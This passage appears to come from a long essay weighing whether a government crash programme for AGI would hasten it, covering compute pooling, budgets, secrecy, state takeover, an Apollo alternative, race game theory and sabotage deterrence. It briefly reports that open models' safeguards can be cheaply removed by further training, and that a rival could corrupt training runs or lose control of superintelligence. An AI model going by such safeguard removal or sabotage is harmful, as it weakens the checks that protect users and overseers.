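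A government that could also commandeer the chips that serve cloud customers and run social-media feeds would gain more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other companies own much of the hardware they do use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so even if the laboratories could be made to merge, a project would also have to deal with the companies that own the hardware.

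Chips have arrived faster than Berg and Ho expected. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity added each year is about 2.5 times that of the year before, and that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States. If those rates held through 2026, the country would end the year with nearly 40 million, though some would not yet be installed. Berg and Ho expected 27 million by the end of 2027. American companies may soon together own enough hardware for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but they have divided it among competing developers and many other uses.

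A government can also pool computing power only once, and the gain shrinks as the industry concentrates. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's computing power, grow a third faster than the world total, and hold about 80% within five years. If they held equal shares by then, giving one of them everyone else's chips would multiply its computing power by 2.5, saving eight months.

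The budget-based estimate has held up less well. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending before the end of 2027, and two of those years have passed. A government that began in January 2027 and spent $244 billion a year could afford 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029, helped by cheaper computing. If companies increased their training compute fourfold a year from Grok 4, they would reach that scale at about the same time without a national project.

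They may not keep growing that fast, which is probably the strongest argument for public money. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's spare chips, fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If a stock-market crash made private investors retreat, a government could keep building, which might save years. But it could not keep doubling a trillion-dollar budget for long unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

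### What money may not hurry

Developers have to run some experiments in sequence. Before an expensive run, they train a series of smaller models to find out what breaks, and the results of each determine the design of the next. Berg and Ho point to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose training took longer and needed far more human effort than the company expected. The project they describe would scale up by nearly three orders of magnitude in under three years, so it would have little time for intermediate steps.

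The way companies use their chips suggests this is a serious problem. At the speeds Berg and Ho assume, OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could have done about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 24 times as much as the largest known training run. Secrecy may explain some of that gap, since developers now disclose little about their newest models. But OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government could switch off the products, but that would anger about a billion users. If it cut the experiments too, it might get its huge run sooner but waste it on a bad design. The year that Berg and Ho estimate a project could save beyond pooling is therefore much less certain than the year saved by pooling.

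Running the same chips for 300 days instead of 100 triples the amount of computation, an increase that would take nine and a half months at fourfold annual growth. But the longer run finishes more than six months later, so the net gain is only about three months.

A shortage of data could also stop the project. Epoch AI's earlier study estimated that the text, images and other material available by 2030 would support training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The Manhattan-sized budget would buy a run at about the low end of that range, so if the low estimate is right, an Apollo-sized budget would pay for extra chips with no new data to train models on. Models can generate more training data, which might remove the limit.

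Berg and Ho also warn that a national project might start during a war, for example over Taiwan, and that Nvidia might then be unable to supply all the chips. Trouble in Korea could also disrupt the supply of memory. According to the Federal Reserve, two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, account for roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as the United States. A war might therefore delay an American project but still leave it ahead of a Chinese one.

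Berg and Ho say a national project could "very substantially accelerate AI progress", but they calculate the growth of computing power, and nobody knows how much of that AGI needs. According to Epoch AI's earlier study, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be as large a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text. If that is not enough for AGI, the project may save no time. If AGI needs far less, companies could reach it while the government was still connecting the power.

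## Third objection: one government in charge, racing a wartime enemy

A government can pool the chips of rival companies only if it can make the companies obey. In 1942 the American government had that kind of power over physicists and factories, and the war gave it a reason to use that power. Martin and Halina base the last three of their five objections on this. They argue that the bomb project had an unusual gathering of experts, almost unlimited state money and the fear of Nazi Germany, and that AI has nothing comparable. They treat secrecy as one of the things that had to be accepted to gather the experts.

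### The conditions of 1942

Many of the physicists who developed nuclear theory fled central Europe in the 1930s. A large number settled in the United States, where universities were also training a strong new generation. Once the country entered the war, the government could put almost all the most useful people to work on the bomb. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, between a third and a half of them at Los Alamos. Martin and Halina suspect that many people who want a Manhattan Project for AI would be appalled to see a government take experts from their jobs, shut them in a remote laboratory and impose a "draconian secrecy regime".

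They also doubt that anyone except a wealthy state could pay for a single project on this scale, and think even a state would probably do so only in wartime. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 after its cost rose to $12 billion, about 70% of the bomb's cost after adjusting for inflation. The war made the bomb easy to afford. By Ord's figures, the whole programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending, and the country spent nearly three times as much on clothing.

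The objection describes the programme that succeeded, though, and other governments were trying too. Ord counts attempts by all five major powers.

| Country | Commitment to atomic research during the war |
|---|---|
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940; its results persuaded the Americans to act |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, cut back after the German invasion of 1941; about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 |
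| United States | Minor from 1939, major from September 1942 |

So the single sponsor belongs to the expensive half of the story. In the cheap half, several governments paid small teams.

Fear of a German bomb was enough to make the Allies hurry, though the German threat was much smaller than they believed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, when the Manhattan Project was just getting under way. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Americans carried on and tested their bomb ten weeks later.

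### Money, experts and secrecy in 2026

Martin and Halina's point about money has held up least well, because companies now invest a larger share of American GDP in AI than the government spent on the bomb when that spending peaked.

In his Financial Times column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic, Tooze calls the Manhattan Project a model of state industrial policy that opened the era of government-funded university science. He traces AI instead to the businesses behind search engines and advertising, which first paid for it with their own cash and then turned to Wall Street. Private money on this scale is less secure than a wartime budget. Groves did not have to show a profit, but investors can lose patience with an AI company before it reaches AGI.

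AI's experts work for competing companies, so several teams solve the same problem without telling one another. This wastes effort, but it also protects the field from one team's mistakes. Ord thinks the American and Soviet bomb programmes gave up on centrifuges, which later proved the best way to separate uranium, mainly because each had committed too early to one basic design. Five AI companies are less likely to all abandon a good idea than one national laboratory is to abandon it.

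Concentration also matters less if a country has plenty of experts. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the Manhattan Project's success to talent and steady research funding, and argues that China is applying both lessons while the United States risks forgetting them. A government can support both without moving scientists to a remote site like Los Alamos.

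AI differs most from the bomb in secrecy. Ord considers the fact that a bomb was feasible one of the most important secrets of the war. Governments hesitated to pay for a weapon that might prove impossible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme again as soon as Hiroshima removed the doubt. An AI company shows its rivals what is feasible whenever it releases a product. Gibbons quotes two writers who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful capability that the public can use and improve.

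Some developers go further and release the model itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders, but nobody can do much to stop an openly released model from spreading. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further.

The leaders' advantage is correspondingly small. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Both figures leave out unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes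 problem, so the real American lead is probably longer.

Data centres are also harder to hide than the Manhattan Project's sites were. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army with building and guarding the secret cities where scientists made the bomb. A rival can photograph a modern data centre by satellite and monitor its electricity use and chip deliveries. A government could still protect a model's weights and training methods.

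Even good security might not gain much time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that spies passed on the plutonium bomb's implosion design and information about uranium enrichment, but the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without them. An AI project would probably repeat some of the Manhattan Project's security failures. The Manhattan Project needed talent too badly to be selective about whom it hired, several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, and its leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about espionage.

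This objection gives little reason to expect AGI later. AI companies have the money and are hurrying because of competition, so they don't need the government funding and wartime urgency that the bomb required in 1942. The objection does weaken any forecast that assumes AGI will take as many years as the bomb did, because there is no reason to expect wartime government spending and stock market investment to produce the same pace. It matters more to the question of whether a national project is wise.

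### Whether the state will take over

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge of AGI because AGI will be vital to military power. But armies also depend on electricity, steel and computers, and governments buy most of these from private firms. They keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AGI is a general input of the same kind, the government can protect its military uses and leave the rest of the industry alone.

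Martin and Halina prefer a similar comparison, with the electrical grid. Private companies built it piece by piece, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. They admit that the grid is less glamorous than the bomb, which is probably why nobody calls for an AI project modelled on it.

Aschenbrenner has a good answer. A thief who copied an AGI's weights would have the product of the most expensive step in building it, whereas nobody can steal a country's electricity supply by copying a file. That gives a government a strong reason to guard the laboratories, much as it guarded the uranium plants. But it could do so without owning them, by imposing security rules on AI companies as it does on the contractors that build bombers.

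The government's involvement grew in the autumn of 2026, in ways that fit this milder version. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). It closes a gap that had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

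In early December, the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit later work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings.

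This is the closest any official has come to the secrecy of the 1940s. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, and the American government later began to block atomic papers systematically. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The bomb's history partly supports her, since German scientists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb two months after the Americans chose to keep it secret.

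Neither measure would bring AGI sooner. One slows Chinese developers and the other would slow a branch of American research, whereas Roosevelt's government stepped in to speed up the bomb. Ackerman (2026) makes the most direct call for a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, but his reason is that he thinks AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer had opposed government control months earlier in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution eventually brings such demands. If the state does take over, it may do so to restrain AI. Aschenbrenner's prediction would then come true without supporting the case for a crash programme.

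### Apollo as the better model

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that the United States should lead in AGI but want it to copy the Apollo Moon programme. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They describe the Manhattan Project as a classified military effort with a single intended use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, trained students, and produced technologies that both soldiers and businesses could use.

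Their main argument concerns trust. Nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, by their count, yet the public turned against it, partly because people associated it with the bomb. A secret military AGI project could do the same to AI. Chessen and Martell also think a country gains more from using a technology widely than from inventing it first. Their programme would therefore:

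- help schools and small businesses adopt AI, and pay for uses in health care, education and government;
- fund research on safety, and on approaches to AGI that companies neglect;
- collect data on how experts solve problems, and build more power stations;
- negotiate with China to keep the competition from becoming dangerous.

The last two aims respond to a weakness in the case for racing, which is that a race to build the most might favour China. Today's methods need enormous amounts of power and construction, which Chessen and Martell say China is better at providing. They report that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

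Advocates of a Manhattan Project can answer that Apollo could be open because nobody could copy a Moon rocket by watching the launch, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights. They would add that spreading AI through the economy takes decades, which is too slow if the first country to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. Chessen and Martell reject that premise and warn against treating AGI as a "wonder weapon". The choice between an Apollo programme and a Manhattan Project therefore depends on whether AGI gives its first owner a lasting lead, which neither precedent can show.

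Apollo shares the bomb's other problem as a model for AI, which is that it had a clear endpoint. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, objects that AI has no such endpoint, like a nuclear weapon or a Moon landing. Chessen and Martell's programme is a long list of useful policies, and no single event would show that it had succeeded, which makes it a poor crash programme.

### How good the evidence of a Chinese race is

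The Commission's case for an AGI programme depends on there being a rival who is also trying to build AGI. Its 2024 report is almost 800 pages long but mentions AGI only where it recommends building it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report gives no direct evidence of this.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of falling behind back to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which American technology and defence companies noticed at once. A country can want to lead an industry without running a crash programme for AGI, as most governments with industrial policies do. CAFE, a commentary site, responds to the official language of the Genesis Mission by pointing out that the United States competes with China but has not declared war on it, whereas the original Manhattan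 Project built a weapon for a war already being fought.

The United States misjudged its race with Germany for the bomb, and later misjudged a missile race with the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s officials expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about forty. The two cases suggest that fear of a rival is a poor guide to what the rival is doing.

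Szilard's defenders could fairly say he was right to worry. German chemists had discovered fission, the German war office started a secret project in 1939, and a government that waited for proof might not have had it until Germany used a bomb. Today's advocates of a crash programme can say the same about China, and can also cite its AI models as evidence. If Chinese laboratories are only three months behind, they could very quickly turn a commercial effort into a race for AGI.

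That is a strong argument for watching China closely. Ord finds it surprising that the British and Americans appear to have spied so little on the German programme, given how much they feared a German bomb. Better intelligence in 1942 would have cost almost nothing compared with the Manhattan Project. The same concern is a weaker argument for racing before the evidence is in, since an American crash programme might persuade China to start its own.

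### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the advocates' assumptions but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The assumptions are that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to be able to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the project before it was finished.

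A project could avoid this in one of three ways. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could stop for safety work. Spying makes the problem worse, because China keeps up if its spies get into the project and has more reason to attack if they don't.

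Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers even if nobody attacks. To give one country a decisive lead, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn to control it. And whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of their own country as well as its enemies, undermining the democracy the project was meant to defend.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which both would rather hold back together, but each would race if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, so even a suspicious government should hold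 back.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If holding back together were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. Aschenbrenner would also reject the value of 2 for winning alone, because he thinks a country that reached superintelligence first and controlled it would be far safer than one that relied on a treaty. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other side did. The trust dilemma would then become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing but both end up worse off than if they had held back. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely the winner is to keep control.

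Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might decide whether to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. A government that considers both outcomes equally bad will go ahead. Inspections that brought the second risk below 10% would reverse the decision. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

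Such inspections are less certain to work than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but in late 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public. An inspector at a data centre could not easily tell whether its chips were training the next model or answering customers' questions.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have little faith in a voluntary moratorium, both for this reason and because armies want the abilities it would ban. They expect states to use sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. A state could corrupt a rival's training runs, attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres, or as a last resort bomb them. Knowing this, no state would try to gain a monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual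 assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

On this view, a Manhattan Project for AGI would be an especially bad idea because it would gather chips and researchers in one desert compound that satellites could see and missiles could reach. Today's commercial data centres are harder to target because they are scattered. Putting the project's data centres underground could take three to five times as long, which might add more time than a national project saves.

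The bomb's history gives this theory mixed support. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, so governments do attack rival projects, at least when they are already at war. But nobody stopped the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. An advocate could reasonably conclude that a nuclear power would be even less likely to bomb data centres on American soil, though it would more readily risk a cyberattack.

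Sabotage also requires knowing which projects to attack, so the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues needs inspections too. They suggest AI inspectors that could check a site without revealing its secrets. If the threat of sabotage failed to deter a rival, the attacks could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, more likely to turn into a war.

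### The calls to slow down

In 2026, people building AI asked for limits on its pace. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo 2026) describes how the resignation of a researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew attention to such warnings in September. The same month, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him.

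In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Two years earlier he had urged democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman cite as a reason for China to feel threatened.

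Nobody running the Manhattan Project made a comparable appeal before the bomb existed. In the Franck Report of 1945, some of the project's physicists in Chicago argued against dropping the bomb and predicted an arms race, but the government went ahead anyway. Martin and Halina see only one real similarity between AI and the Manhattan Project, which is that technical experts may have little say over what they create. The heads of AI companies still have a say, and would probably lose much of it in a national project.

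Gibbons thinks this power is itself a danger. She compares an AI company's chief executive, who can decide to release a model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She finds the nuclear analogy useful here, although she thinks it misleads policymakers in other ways. She also wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats. A Manhattan Project would give the president one more decision, so it would do little to address her concern about one person holding such power.

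Tooze notes that people immediately suspected the companies of spreading fear to get rules that would protect their fragile monopoly. He thinks the nuclear comparison replaces businessmen who have huge conflicts of interest with scientists wrestling with their consciences. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, since rules that large companies can afford to follow may keep small ones out. But a mandatory wait would hurt the leading companies most, because they could lose their lead.

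The practical difficulty is that a wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the American lead, since China's best open model is three months behind the best public American ones. The chip rule could make waiting safer. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to overseas data centres. Slowing China is therefore compatible with slowing American companies, though a Chinese government that felt cornered might start its own crash programme.

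Such waits could affect when AGI arrives as much as a national project would. Suppose a company now takes six months to build each much stronger model and could make no progress while it waited. Each cycle would then take eight or nine months, and AGI that was three years away would take four to four and a half. That delay of 12 to 18 months is about as much time as many versions of Berg and Ho's project would save.
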